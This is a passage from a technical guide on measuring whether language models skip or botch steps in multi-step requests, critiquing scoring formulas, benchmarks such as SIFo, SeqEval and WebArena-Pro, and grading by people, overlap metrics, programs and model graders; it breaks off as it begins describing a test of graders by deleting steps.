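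The two works average differently, though. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) averages the share of requirements met in each instruction, whereas Wen and colleagues pool the questions from all instructions, so instructions with more questions count for more. Suppose a model does both steps of a two-step query and five steps of a ten-step query. Pooling gives 7 out of 12, or 58%, and averaging the two queries' scores gives 75%. An evaluator whose queries vary in length needs to state which method they used.

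A current version of dependency scoring comes from Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WebArena-Pro*. Their benchmark has 300 tasks for AI agents on 20 web applications that resemble services such as Slack and Spotify. People wrote a few pass-or-fail criteria for each task and recorded which criteria depend on which. Their partial completion score, $S$, is the share of a task's $n$ criteria that the agent meets:

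$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if criterion $i$ and all its prerequisites pass, and 0 otherwise. The task counts as a success only when $S = 1$, so partial credit never changes the success rate. If every step depends on the one before, $S$ is depth divided by the number of steps. For the shop's query, that gives 60% for Model A and 70% for Model B.

OpenAI's Codex running GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place, each completing 62.3% of tasks. Their partial completion scores were 75.0% and 73.5%, respectively. OpenCode running Kimi 3.1 Pro completed slightly fewer tasks, 60.7%, but its partial score of 73.8% was just above Claude Code's. These gaps are too small to rank the three with confidence. The partial scores are more useful for describing the failures, since 375 of 633 failed runs across five such agents earned some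 credit.

Partial credit depends on how the evaluator divides the task. In one WebArena-Pro task, the agent has to create a file about a client meeting, and the four criteria include viewing a chat history and typing a name for the new file. An agent that did only those two things would get half the credit without producing the file. Neither action is a step the user requested, so $S$ can't substitute for the step rate unless the criteria match the requested outputs.

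Dependency scoring can also be too harsh. Model B never named the most serious complaint in review 5, yet it wrote a suitable reply to that complaint. The rule fails the reply because the earlier step is missing, even though the shop could send the reply as written. It would also fail the correct verdict on the parcel comment because the comment was mistranslated. A model doesn't always use its written answer to one step when it does the next, even if the query makes the second step depend on the first, so it makes sense to report the score both with and without the rule.

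### Half marks

Some steps are only partly done. *DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits 150 everyday search tasks into subtasks and scores how well a response follows each one as 0, 0.5 or 1. A score of 1 means that the response meets all the essential requirements, and 0 means that it omits the content or answers something else. In the paper's example of a 0.5, the user asks for the year's top ten films with their directors, and the response lists all ten films but leaves out some of the directors.

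Half marks for partly finished steps are fairer than a plain pass or fail, but their average is harder to interpret. Four half-finished steps average 0.5, as do two finished steps and two missing ones, even though the first answer needs more detail throughout and the second needs two more steps. Keeping the mark for each step, or at least the number of zeros, preserves this difference.

Han and colleagues also keep following an instruction apart from getting the facts right. Let $ins_k$ be the mark for following subtask $k$, let $fac_k$ be the share of its factual claims that are correct, and let $\delta_k$ be 1 if the subtask calls for facts and 0 if it doesn't. Their factuality score is

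$$Fac = \frac{\sum_k \delta_k \cdot ins_k \cdot fac_k}{\sum_k \delta_k \cdot ins_k}$$

A missing subtask has $ins_k = 0$ and drops out of both sums in the factuality score. This stops an omission from counting as a factual error, but it also lets a model raise its score by skipping whatever it would get wrong. A model that answers four subtasks and gets every claim in one of them wrong scores 75%, but it would score 100% if it skipped that one. The factuality score should therefore be reported alongside the instruction score.

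In the 2026 results, the 17 systems averaged between 0.92 and 0.99 for following instructions, but the share of subtasks that met every criterion ranged from 12% to 48%. The systems did most of what users asked for, but much of it was flawed. An evaluator who looked only at whether they attempted each subtask would have concluded that they had almost nothing left to improve.

Some omissions matter more to the user than others. For each subtask, the task writers estimated how useful a response would be if only that subtask were missing, and Han and colleagues used those estimates to calculate an overall score from 1 to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 with search tools scored 2.79 and Grok 3 Deep Research scored 2.48, although Grok met every criterion on 30% of subtasks and Claude on 26%. For the shop, a missing reply is probably worse than a missing list of complaints, but the unweighted scores don't reflect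 that difference.

### Which scores to report together

An evaluation should report the all-steps rate and the all-correct rate together. The difference between them is the share of answers that attempt every step but get at least one wrong, which is 20% for Model A and zero for Model B. The evaluation should also report the step rate and the correct-step rate, with separate figures for each query length, because the whole-answer scores fall with length anyway. The share of answers that attempt the step at each position shows whether omissions cluster at the start or the end. Depth and dependency scores are worth adding only when the steps depend on each other.

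A single average can't replace this set. One model might drop the last step of every four-step query, while another completes three queries out of four and returns nothing for the fourth. Both have a step rate of 75%, but the all-steps rate is zero for the first model and 75% for the second. The first model may have learned to stop too early. The second may be refusing certain topics or hitting a software error, which more training on multi-step examples would be unlikely to fix.

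Averaging over different criteria can even hide an improvement. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) describe an attempt to improve the diagrams that Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct wrote as code from plain-English descriptions. After changes to the prompt, the score for logic rose from 67.71 to 80.58, but the combined score, which also covered criteria such as syntax and completeness, fell. They suggest that improving the logic may have made the diagrams less complete. Someone who saw only the combined score would have rejected the new prompt without learning that it had improved the logic.

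## Choosing or building the test queries

A model's all-steps rate depends heavily on which queries the evaluator uses. Hu and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B on examples from the Flan Collection. The tuned model attempted every step in 79.8% of its answers to open-ended requests, but in 5.0% of its answers to prompts that asked it to translate a passage, reason about a question and then answer the question. Before comparing models, an evaluator needs to decide what kind of steps to request, how to check them, how many to put in a query and who should write them.

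### Separate or dependent steps

The steps in "Translate this review and suggest a name for our new tea" are separate, but in "Add up these invoices, then convert the total to euros" the second step depends on the first.

Separate steps are better for finding omissions. If the model leaves out the tea name, the translation is unaffected, so the evaluator knows what went wrong. The evaluator can also swap the steps, or remove one, and see what changes. Dependent steps test whether a model can carry a result through a series of steps, but a wrong total also makes the conversion wrong.

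In their paper on the SIFo benchmark, Chen and colleagues argue that each step in a test query should depend on the one before. They say that independent steps often have little to do with each other, that a model's success may depend on the order of the steps, and that a translation and an answer to a question need different measures. They cite Hu and colleagues' translate-then-answer queries, in which a model can answer the question without translating anything. They reason that dependent steps allow only one order, and that checking the last step covers all the others.

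These are fair points about comparing models on a single number, but they are weaker as advice for finding skipped steps. A query whose last step works without the first is useful for that purpose because the model can skip the first. A fixed order also doesn't remove the effect of position, because the last step in a SIFo query is always the one that builds on the most earlier work. Every model that Chen and colleagues tested got worse from step to step, which they attributed to errors carrying forward. Position may also have contributed, and their design can't separate the two.

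### What a check of the last step misses

SIFo has 800 queries, 200 for each of four tasks:

- **Text modification** gives the model a passage of 25 to 45 words from Wikipedia and three to five instructions to insert, replace or delete words. A program wrote these queries.
- **Question answering** alternates between a question about a passage and an instruction to rewrite the passage as if the answer were different. Each query has four or six steps.
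- **Mathematics** uses school word problems that GPT-4 split into two to six smaller problems.
- **Security rules** describes a system with a password or a list of authorised users, followed by three to five commands. The model should carry out only the valid ones. GPT-4 wrote these queries from 20 examples by the researchers.

The table shows the percentage of queries that five of the eleven models completed, judged by checking the last step. The results date from 2024, and the GPT-4 version is from June 2023.

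| Model | Text modification | Question answering | Mathematics | Security rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.5 | 37.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34.0 | 43.5 | 92.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama3-70B | 18.0 | 39.0 | 87.0 | 72.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 6.5 | 8.0 | 61.0 | 34.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 52.0 | 30.0 |

GPT-4 completed more than twice as many mathematics queries as text-modification queries, although the queries in both tasks average four steps. The kind of step can therefore matter far more than the number of steps, and a result such as "GPT-4 completes four-step queries 42.5% of the time" would be meaningless unless we know the task.

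Chen and colleagues treat a query as fully correct if its last step is correct, but their own results show that this doesn't always hold. Every text-modification query has at least three steps, so an answer that gets all of them right has a depth of at least 3. If a share $f$ of the answers are right throughout, the mean depth $\bar{d}$ has to satisfy

$$\bar{d} \geq 3f$$

For Llama3-70B, $f = 0.18$ would give a mean depth of at least 0.54 if every answer that passed the last check had also passed the earlier ones. The reported depth is 0.40, so at most 27 of the 200 answers can be fully correct, even allowing for rounding. Since 36 answers passed the last check, at least nine of them must have failed an earlier step.

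A misprint in the depth column could also produce this mismatch, and the column seems to contain one. It gives Qwen2-7B a depth of 0.28, although that model got fewer than 0.2 steps right per query. A second check doesn't use depth. Llama3-70B got 16.63% of text-modification steps right but supposedly completed 18.00% of the queries. GPT-4's step accuracy on the same task, 51.02%, doesn't match any whole number of steps out of 800, so Chen and colleagues seem to have calculated the share of correct steps in each query and then averaged over queries. A fully correct answer counts as 100% in that average, so the average can't be lower than the percentage of fully correct answers.

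A model can skip a step and still give the correct answer, as one query in their error analysis shows. Given a passage about iTunes, the model has to delete "media", delete "the", insert "Axis" before each "iTunes", and finally delete "Axis". A model that skips the insertion has nothing to delete in the last step, so it still produces the right text. Similarly, in the security task, a command with an outdated password should change nothing, so a model that overlooks the command gives the same list as one that correctly rejects it.

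For text edits, a short program can find queries where skipping a step wouldn't change the final text, before testing begins. It applies all the edits, then applies them again with each step left out in turn, and flags the query if any omission gives the same final text. For tasks that a program can't carry out, the evaluator has to check the output of every step.

SIFo is also a poor measure of how often models skip a step. Its prompts require a labelled entry for each instruction. This makes the answers easy to mark, but it also reminds the model of every step, and a user who types three requests into a chat window gives no such reminder.

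### The order of the steps

In a preliminary experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether the order of constraints matters when it shouldn't. They added six constraints to each of 20 writing requests. Two applied to the whole text (writing in lower case, for example), two to several sentences, and two to only a few words. They put each set in all 720 possible orders and gave the resulting 14,400 prompts to Llama2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct.

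How often a model met a constraint varied with the constraint's position. The best position differed between the models and, within a model, between the types of constraint. This is good evidence that order can matter, but all the prompts come from only 20 requests, and the items in each prompt are constraints on one text. An evaluator can't use it to decide where in a query to put a translation or summary task.

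Testing every order is rarely practical. A cheaper method comes from Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, who joined questions from existing benchmarks into longer prompts. They arranged the $N$ questions of a benchmark in a circle and started a new prompt at each one. With $s$ questions per prompt, prompt number $i$ is

$$q_i,\; q_{i+1},\; \dots,\; q_{i+s-1}$$

and the count returns to $q_1$ after $q_N$. This produces only $N$ prompts, yet every question appears exactly once in each position, so a difference between positions can't come from harder questions landing in one of them.

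The rotation balances positions but keeps the same questions next to each other. Question 8 comes right after question 7 in every prompt except the one that starts with question 8. If question 7 leads models to ramble, question 8 will look harder than it is. Repeating the test with the questions shuffled into a new circular order would reveal this.

Pan and colleagues found that reasoning models were more accurate on earlier questions, and that the models they compared did better when easy questions came before hard ones. This was partly because the models skipped questions. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, skipping questions was one of the two most common errors made by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. It often focused on the first question even though the prompt told it to answer all of them in order.

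At least one newer model seems not to have this problem. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, gave seven open models 20 mathematics problems at a time. Most were less accurate on problems towards the end of the prompt, but Qwen3.8 27B was equally accurate throughout. An evaluator still can't assume this of an untested model, and rotating the steps takes little effort if they are separate.

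### Letting a model expand ordinary requests

Hu and colleagues built SeqEval, a test whose steps have no single right answer. They started with AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests for comparing chat models, and had GPT-4-Turbo expand each request over four rounds. In the first round, GPT-4-Turbo split the task in two, added a task before it, or added one after it, with equal probability. In later rounds, it could only add a task before or after.

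Each round adds one task, so the queries have two tasks after the first round and five after the fourth. The final test mixes queries from the four rounds in the proportions 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, for an average of four tasks per query. Hu and colleagues used other models to write their multi-step training data, so their retrained models did not learn from queries written by the model that wrote the test.

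They also scored each round separately. The table gives the all-steps rates, in percent, for two instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and Cohere's Command R.

| Model | 2 tasks | 3 tasks | 4 tasks | 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca-tuned | 83.0 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, Flan-tuned | 83.0 | 80.7 | 86.7 | 77.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 91.4 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 89.4 |
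| Command R | 90.3 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 91.7 |

The rates barely fall as tasks are added, and Command R scores highest with five. This is surprising, because the rates would fall much faster if the models skipped each task independently. The Alpaca-tuned model scored 83.0% on two tasks, or about 91% per task, which predicts only 63% on five tasks ($0.911^5$), but it scored 81.4%. The same calculation predicts 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored 89.4%.

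One possible reason is that the omissions cluster in the same answers, perhaps because the model refuses some requests. Another is that an answer can easily cover the added tasks by accident. The grader may also have become more lenient as the queries grew. The published rates fit all three explanations.

### Why SeqEval looks so mild

In the repeat-and-answer test, the Alpaca-tuned Llama-3-8B did both steps in 27% of its replies, but the rate listed for it on SeqEval's two-task queries is 83.0%. The two figures probably come from different models with the same label. For the SeqEval experiments, Hu and colleagues replaced all the training answers with new ones from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the new answers to Alpaca's instructions averaged 296 tokens. A model trained on long, thorough answers is likely to cover more of any query.

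Better training answers can't be the whole explanation, though. The Flan-tuned model also learned from regenerated answers, but it scored 79.8% on SeqEval and 5.0% on the translation queries. Those queries were harder in some ways, since the passages came in ten languages and a program checked for overlap with a known English text. But the same base model scored 82.0% on them after retraining on multi-step examples, so it could translate the passages and pass the check, and most of the gap must come from the tests.

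The grading is one possible cause. GPT-4-Turbo gave each SeqEval answer a single yes or no, while people counted the steps in the repeat-and-answer test. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of human evaluation is a limitation of both SeqEval's construction and its scores.

The queries may be another cause, and perhaps the bigger one. In an example from the rewriting prompt, a request to describe the structure of an atom becomes a request to describe its basic components and then explain how they are organised and interact. Any decent answer to the original request would cover both parts. About a third of the two-task queries are splits of this kind. Even when the rewriting model added a task, it was instructed to keep the response "the same or similar" to the original one. By contrast, an ordinary answer to a multiple-choice question never includes a copy of the question by chance.

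An evaluator could measure this overlap by having the model answer the original AlpacaEval request, then having the grader mark that answer against the expanded query, which the model has never seen. If 60% of these answers passed, a score of 83% on the expanded queries would mostly reflect how thorough the model's answers are, and only the other 23 points would reflect any response to the added tasks. Hu and colleagues report no such comparison, so it isn't clear how much of SeqEval's mildness comes from overlap.

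The remedy is to add steps that a good answer to the rest of the query would never contain by chance, such as the second step in "Explain how vaccines work, then translate your explanation into Spanish." Replacing that step with "then say why they are useful" would not work, because many explanations of vaccines mention their use anyway.

### Joining tasks that a program can check

Steps with known answers take less work to mark than open-ended ones, and the marks don't depend on anyone's judgement. But the marking program may check something superficial. Zhou and Shbita tested an imaginary model that answers every request with "AAA". It scored 17.55 on IFEval, a popular test of constraints that a program can verify, while OpenAI's GPT-2, a real but very old model, scored 19.72. "AAA" contains no commas and few words, so it meets some constraints by accident. Running a constant answer through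 a new test's checker takes a few minutes and shows what a model can score with no effort.

Even on a checkable test, a low score can mean either that the model couldn't do one of the tasks or that it could do each task but not all of them together. To distinguish these, Li and colleagues first tested each task alone and kept only those that a model solved in three out of three attempts. They then joined 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these tasks into one prompt. Any large loss of accuracy should then come from combining the tasks.

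This method requires measuring the baseline again after the tasks are selected. Suppose a model solves a kind of task 80% of the time. About half of these tasks will pass the selection, since $0.8^3$ is 0.51, but the model will still solve only 80% of them on later attempts. If the evaluator assumed a baseline of 100%, joining the tasks would appear to lower accuracy by 20 points even if it had no effect. Li and colleagues avoided this by rerunning the selected tasks alone and using those results as the baseline.

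In their tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a current frontier model, lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy when a prompt contained ten difficult science questions, measured on questions it had answered correctly three times in a row when asked individually. All seven open models they tested on the same questions also lost accuracy. Combining simple factual questions in one prompt generally did no harm.

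Very little of this was skipping. When a reply has fewer answers than questions, the program can't match them up and records a failure. Such failures were rare on every dataset except AIME, where most came from missing answers. So when recent models are given clearly tagged questions, combining tasks seems to lead to wrong answers more often than missing ones, with omissions mainly when the tasks are very demanding.

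These prompts differ from everyday multi-step queries because all the tasks in a prompt come from the same dataset. A model that has answered nine science questions has an obvious pattern to continue when it reaches the tenth, which it wouldn't have in a query like "Translate this, summarise it and suggest a title". The same method would work with mixed tasks, such as a short translation, a sum and a factual question, as long as the model can do each one alone.

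The evaluator should also read some of the failed replies. One small model, a version of Qwen3 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, fell from 81.5% to 28.6% on simple factual questions when they came six at a time. This happened because it often stopped using the required answer format, so the scoring program couldn't read its answers. Pan and colleagues deliberately asked for a simple format and found no violations of it in the four models whose errors they examined.

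### How many steps

Two-step queries are quick to mark by hand. They were enough to show that the Alpaca-tuned models skip steps, but they are too easy for stronger models. Longer queries can reveal more differences between models, but they can also be too hard to be useful.

*EIFBENCH* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has some of the most complex test queries. Its 1,000 queries, mostly in Chinese, contain 6 to 12 tasks each. Some tasks are separate, some form chains, and some apply only if a condition holds. Each query also has about 74 constraints across its tasks. The best of the 18 models tested met every constraint in only two of the 450 queries about two-person dialogues, and most models did so in none.

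Such a result provides almost no information about skipped steps. With 74 constraints, even a model that met each one 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete fewer than half of the queries, since $0.99^{74}$ is about 0.48. The grader also scores constraints rather than tasks, so an omitted task looks much the same as one that the model did while breaking every constraint. Eight tasks with at most one constraint each would be far more informative for finding omissions.

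A long query may also be impossible to satisfy. For example, a generated query might ask for a summary "in one sentence" and later for "the third sentence of your summary". *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of constraints in conversations, keeps a task only if a strong model can meet every constraint in it. Even after that filter, the best of 14 models met all the constraints in fewer than half of the tasks that a program can check. The same filter would work for multi-step queries, but it discards anything the strong model can't do, so the evaluator shouldn't use the test to rank that model against others.

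A good test set includes queries of several lengths, with the longer ones containing the steps of the shorter ones. For example, an evaluator can extend a two-step query to four and then eight steps, keeping the original two in place, and check whether the model still does those two. If the short and long queries are unrelated, the evaluator can't tell whether the model skips more steps because the query is longer or because the steps are harder.

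### Natural or generated wording

Generated queries are easy to produce, and the evaluator can control exactly what they contain, but they may ask for things nobody would want. GPT-4-Turbo had to add a task to every SeqEval query in every round. When Hu and colleagues used a similar process on Alpaca's training examples, they allowed the rewriting model to leave a query unchanged, and by the second round it did so 63% of the time. A writer with that option might therefore not have made many of the later additions in SeqEval.

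Queries from real users avoid this, but they are hard to collect in useful numbers. Only 40 of the 174 test items in *CCR-Bench* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2026) come from the logs of a working medical system, although the paper describes the items as "derived entirely from real-world industrial scenarios". Another 64 started as requests from public datasets, which Gemini 2.5 Pro made more complex and experts then revised. The remaining 70 are workflows in simulated settings, including flight booking and mazes.

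Forty queries give only a rough estimate. If a model completes half of them, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points in either direction. Xue and colleagues also favoured log entries with several steps, multiple constraints or distracting information. This makes the test harder, but the success rate no longer represents what users typically experience.

Real queries are also harder to mark. Someone might write "can you fix this email and make it friendlier, and I need a subject line too". This could be two steps or three, depending on whether making the email friendlier counts as a task or as a constraint on the corrected text. The evaluator has to list the steps before reading any answers, or they may be tempted to drop a step that most models missed.

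A compromise is to have people write the parts and a program combine them. *FireBench* (2026) does this for simulated customer-support conversations, in which a model must collect 10 to 15 items of information in a fixed order. A program draws the items from a pool of about 70, and people vetted the possible answers. The model asks one question per turn, so these aren't multi-step queries, but a program could combine steps from a pool into a single message in the same way.

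Fresh combinations also make it harder for a model to score well because it is familiar with the test. Zhou and Shbita point out that Tulu 3, an open recipe for training models, includes a dataset with the same structure as IFEval. A model trained on that dataset may score well on IFEval and still struggle with types of constraints it hasn't seen. They also cite a study in which IFEval scores fell by as much as 61.8% after researchers reworded the prompts or changed the order of the instructions.

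Someone who mainly wants to find skipped steps could generate a few hundred queries by combining separate, checkable tasks, varying the wording and rotating the order of the steps. They could then add a few dozen real queries from a public source such as WildChat. The reported results would come from the generated queries. If the models rank very differently on the real ones, the wording of the generated queries is probably the first thing to check.

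## Deciding whether each step was done

After writing the queries and listing their steps, the evaluator must mark whether each answer attempts each step and whether it gets the step right. Four methods are common, and each suits different steps.

| Method | Steps it handles well | Mistakes to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Human reading | Any step, including titles, advice and replies | High cost; people overlook some omissions too |
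| Text overlap with an expected output | Copying a given text | Fails poor attempts; gives credit for partial copies |
| A program that checks a rule | Sums, multiple-choice answers, word edits, code that has to run | Rejects unexpected formats; passes text that fits the rule by accident |
| A model grader | Open-ended steps in large numbers | Passes answers with something missing; miscounts |

An evaluator can use several of these on one query. If the query is "Add up these invoices, translate the note and suggest a subject line", a program can check the total, while a person or a model grader has to judge the rest. Zhou and Shbita recommend this kind of split. For the diagrams in their study, a program can test whether the code is valid, so the model grader only has to judge the content. This matters because model graders are inconsistent. On ComplexBench, one grader's scores varied by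 up to 2% when it marked the same answers again.

### What human reading costs

Human marks are the standard for judging the other methods, but they are expensive. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) had three experts mark five models' answers to 50 instructions, one requirement at a time. The experts cost $1,416, at $59 an hour. Crowd workers cost $187.50 and agreed with the experts' majority on 84% of the marks. GPT-4 cost $19.40 and agreed with it on 89%.

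The experts also disagreed with each other about the answers of at least two of the five models on 30 to 40% of the questions. Some of the wording made disagreement hard to avoid, such as whether a title was "appealing" or a letter was "around 250 words". People should agree more often on whether there is a title, which is a good reason to mark whether a step was attempted separately from how well it was done.

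*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham et al., 2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted mistakes. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. A reader with a list of the requested steps should do better than one who just reads the answer and judges whether it seems complete.

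### Overlap can rank models the wrong way round

ROUGE-L measures the overlap between two texts by finding the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even with other words in between. Copying should be the ideal task for it, since there is only one expected output. But when Hu and colleagues used it on the repeat-and-answer test, the scores often disagreed with what people found in the replies:

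| Model | ROUGE-L | Replies that repeat the question (human count) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 63 | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 50 | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca-tuned | 42 | 33% |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on multi-step examples | 39 | 99% |
| Llama-2-13B, base | 10 | 10% |

The base Llama-3-8B had the highest ROUGE-L score of the eleven models tested, although people found a repetition in fewer than half of its replies. The trained Llama-2-13B repeated the question almost every time, but its ROUGE-L score was 24 points lower.

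A different cut-off probably wouldn't fix this, because one that passed most of the genuine repetitions would probably also pass many replies that don't repeat the question. If the averages cover all 100 replies, the base Llama-3-8B's 41 repetitions can contribute at most 41 points to its average of 63. The other 59 replies, which people said did not repeat the question, must then have averaged at least 37. The trained Llama-2-13B's 99 genuine repetitions averaged only about 39.

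The way ROUGE-L is usually calculated shows how a real repetition can score so low. Let $R$ be the share of the expected text that the matching series covers and $P$ the share of the model's text that it covers. The score is

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the question has 20 words. A reply that copies all 20 and adds 60 words of explanation has $R = 1$ and $P = 0.25$, so it scores 0.40. A reply that copies 12 words and stops has $R = 0.6$ and $P = 1$, so it scores 0.75. The second reply scores higher even though only the first repeats the whole question. Hu and colleagues say they scored the repeated content, so extra text may not explain their results, but a reversal like this is easy to produce.

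They also report BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, so a synonym can count as a partial match. It ranged only from 81 to 93 across the eleven models, while the human counts ranged from 10% to 99%. The base Llama-3-8B scored 91, one point above the trained Llama-2-13B.

Hu and colleagues also used ROUGE-L for the XQuAD translations, where a bad translation can look like a missing one. By this measure, a Mistral-7B trained to translate before answering did both steps for 96% of the German questions but 5% of the Thai ones. The model may have skipped some of the Thai translations, since its training examples included German and not Thai, but it seems at least as likely that it translated them badly. Reading 20 of the Thai replies could probably show which happened, and this matters because the two problems need different fixes.

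### A model grader and a program on the same answers

A program that checks a rule always gives the same response the same mark, but the rule has to allow for every acceptable response. The bullet-point checker in *When Instructions Multiply* counts lines that begin with an asterisk or a hyphen. This is fair in that test because the prompt specifies asterisks. If a user asked only for "three bullet points" and the model used round bullets, the same code would find none.

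A program can often check whether a model attempted a step, but not how well the model did it. For example, it can detect a passage in Spanish without being able to verify that the passage is a faithful translation.

*When Instructions Multiply* also compares its programs with a model grader. The table shows the share of answers that each of them passed as meeting every constraint:

| Constraints per prompt | Program | GPT-4o as grader |
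|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.213 | 0.657 |

The program's figures match the paper's results from testing GPT-4o, so GPT-4o was apparently grading its own answers. The grading prompt contained no worked examples.

These figures allow us to work out how lenient the grader was. With ten constraints, 78.7% of the answers failed the program's check. Even if the grader passed every answer that deserved it, those would account for only 21.3 of the 65.7 points. The rest must be failing answers, so the share of failing answers that it passed was at least

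$$\frac{0.657 - 0.213}{1 - 0.213} = \frac{0.444}{0.787} \approx 0.56$$

The paper says that the grader inflates scores more as constraints are added, and the gap between the two columns does grow. But the same calculation for five constraints gives 0.241 divided by 0.426, or about 0.57, so the grader may have been equally lenient both times. The gap may be bigger at ten constraints only because there were more failing answers for the grader to wrongly pass.

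The 56% miss rate probably doesn't apply to skipped steps. The test uses constraints rather than steps, and many of them require counting, such as using the letter "m" at least six times, which language models are often bad at. A missing translation should be much easier to notice. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and it was grading its own work, so it may have repeated the same mistakes. The result is still a good reason to use a program to check anything countable.

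### SeqEval's single question

SeqEval does all its grading with a model, GPT-4-Turbo. The grader receives the user's query and the response, with instructions to consider whether the response "fulfilled all the questions or requests" and its overall quality. It replies with a yes or no and a rating from 1 to 5, for example "No, 2".

This method takes only one call per answer, but a "no" doesn't show which step was missing, so the evaluator can't calculate a step rate or find out whether omissions cluster at the end. The grader also has to work out the steps for itself, and its reply doesn't show whether it found them all. If it misses the same step as the model, it will pass an incomplete answer.

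The prompt is also unclear about whether a step attempted wrongly is done. Wrong attempts count toward the all-steps rate, but a response that translates a text badly hasn't really "fulfilled" the request. The next sentence of the prompt is about whether all questions "have been answered", which is closer to the rate's definition. One grader might fail a wrong answer that another might pass.

Asking about quality in the same call could also affect the yes-or-no answer. A response might seem complete just because it is long and fluent. Across the models that Hu and colleagues tested, the yes rate and the quality score rose together, from 23.1% and 1.96 out of 5 for the weakest model to 92.4% and 4.69 for the strongest. We would expect some correlation anyway, because leaving out a step makes an answer worse. An evaluator could test whether the quality question itself has an effect by grading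 the same answers with and without it.

### One question per step

An alternative is to ask a separate question about each step. InFoBench does this for requirements of all kinds. For a request to write ten hotel reviews and then summarise them in two sentences, one question is whether the text includes a summary after the reviews, and another is whether the summary has two sentences.

Yes-or-no questions made people's marks more consistent. When Qin and colleagues asked three experts to rate whole answers from 1 to 5, their agreement on which of two models had done better was 0.284, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the experts answered yes-or-no questions instead, agreement was 0.532, which is still only moderate and comes from just 50 instructions.

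When using GPT-4 as the grader, Qin and colleagues asked it the questions one after another in a single conversation, so its earlier answers stayed in context. They report that this worked better than asking all the questions at once or each in a fresh conversation. They left the original instruction out of the prompt because the questions were supposed to cover it. The grader therefore can't detect a request that is missing from the checklist.

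That makes it important to check the checklist itself. In *XIFBench* (2025), GPT-4o extracted the yes-or-no questions from each instruction, and two annotators then reviewed the questions for 60 instructions. They checked, among other things, whether the instruction explicitly stated each requirement. For a multi-step query, the evaluator should also check that every requested step has a question.

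InFoBench's questions need one change before they can measure skipped steps. Its grader has to answer "no" if there is even a minor mistake, and also if the relevant content is missing, so a "no" could mean either. It is better to ask two questions about each step:

- Does the answer contain a Spanish translation of the explanation?
- If so, is the translation accurate?

The answers give the two marks that the scores need.

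The question given to the grader should refer to the output itself. In one InFoBench example, a user asked for an eviction notice and the model replied with little more than a restatement of the request, beginning "Generated an eviction notice for tenant John Smith". GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether the notice included the tenant's name, although there was no notice. A grader could make the same mistake with an answer that ends "I have also suggested a title" without giving one. Asking the grader to quote the title before it answers would make this less likely.

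Checklists don't improve every kind of grading. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of generating them. Using checklists for only some questions tended to help graders choose the better of two answers, but it helped less consistently when graders scored answers directly. These checklists were for judging general quality, where it is often unclear what to list. The steps in a query are much easier to list because the user has stated them.

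### Noticing what isn't there

Separate questions matter even more for omissions, because language models are much worse at finding missing text than added text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The best model averaged 71.2% on a score that penalises both missed lines and false reports. When the researchers inserted lines instead, the three models they tested scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code changes.

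Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single skipped step may be hard to detect. They did much better when a marker showed where each gap was. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism handles gaps poorly because a gap contains no text to attend to. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

In 2026, Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in graders. They made copies of clinical notes and deleted, added or altered one fact in each. They then gave the grader the consultation transcript with one version of the note at a time, and measured how often it scored the flawed copy below the original. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%. Across eight grader designs, the result was 79 to 94% for added or altered facts, but only 50 to 63% for deleted ones.

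Asking the grader whether anything important was missing didn't solve the problem. Graders that answered yes or no flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with a deletion, but also 32% of the complete notes. SeqEval uses a similar question in its prompt.

Giving the grader particular facts to look for helped. When Fox and colleagues added a list of facts to the prompt but still asked for one overall score, the share of deletions ranked correctly rose from 57% to 63%. When the grader instead marked each fact on a similar list "present" or "absent", the share reached 79%. The separate verdicts therefore seem to matter more than the list. Letting the grader reason at length raised the share to only 67% without a list and 70% with one.

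How the verdicts were combined also made a large difference. Each note had about 38 facts to check, so one missing fact barely changed the average. At the same rate of false alarms, averaging the verdicts caught 7.6% of the notes with a deletion, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%. The all-steps rate works like the second method, since one missing step is enough to fail an answer.

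None of these methods worked very well. The most sensitive usable one caught 36.9% of the notes with a deletion and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. A multi-step query should be much easier to grade, because the user has named its few steps, while the graders of clinical notes had to work out which of the many facts in a conversation mattered. This is a prediction that evaluators can test on their own graders.

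### Testing a grader by deleting steps

The test needs complete answers, and copies of them with one step removed:

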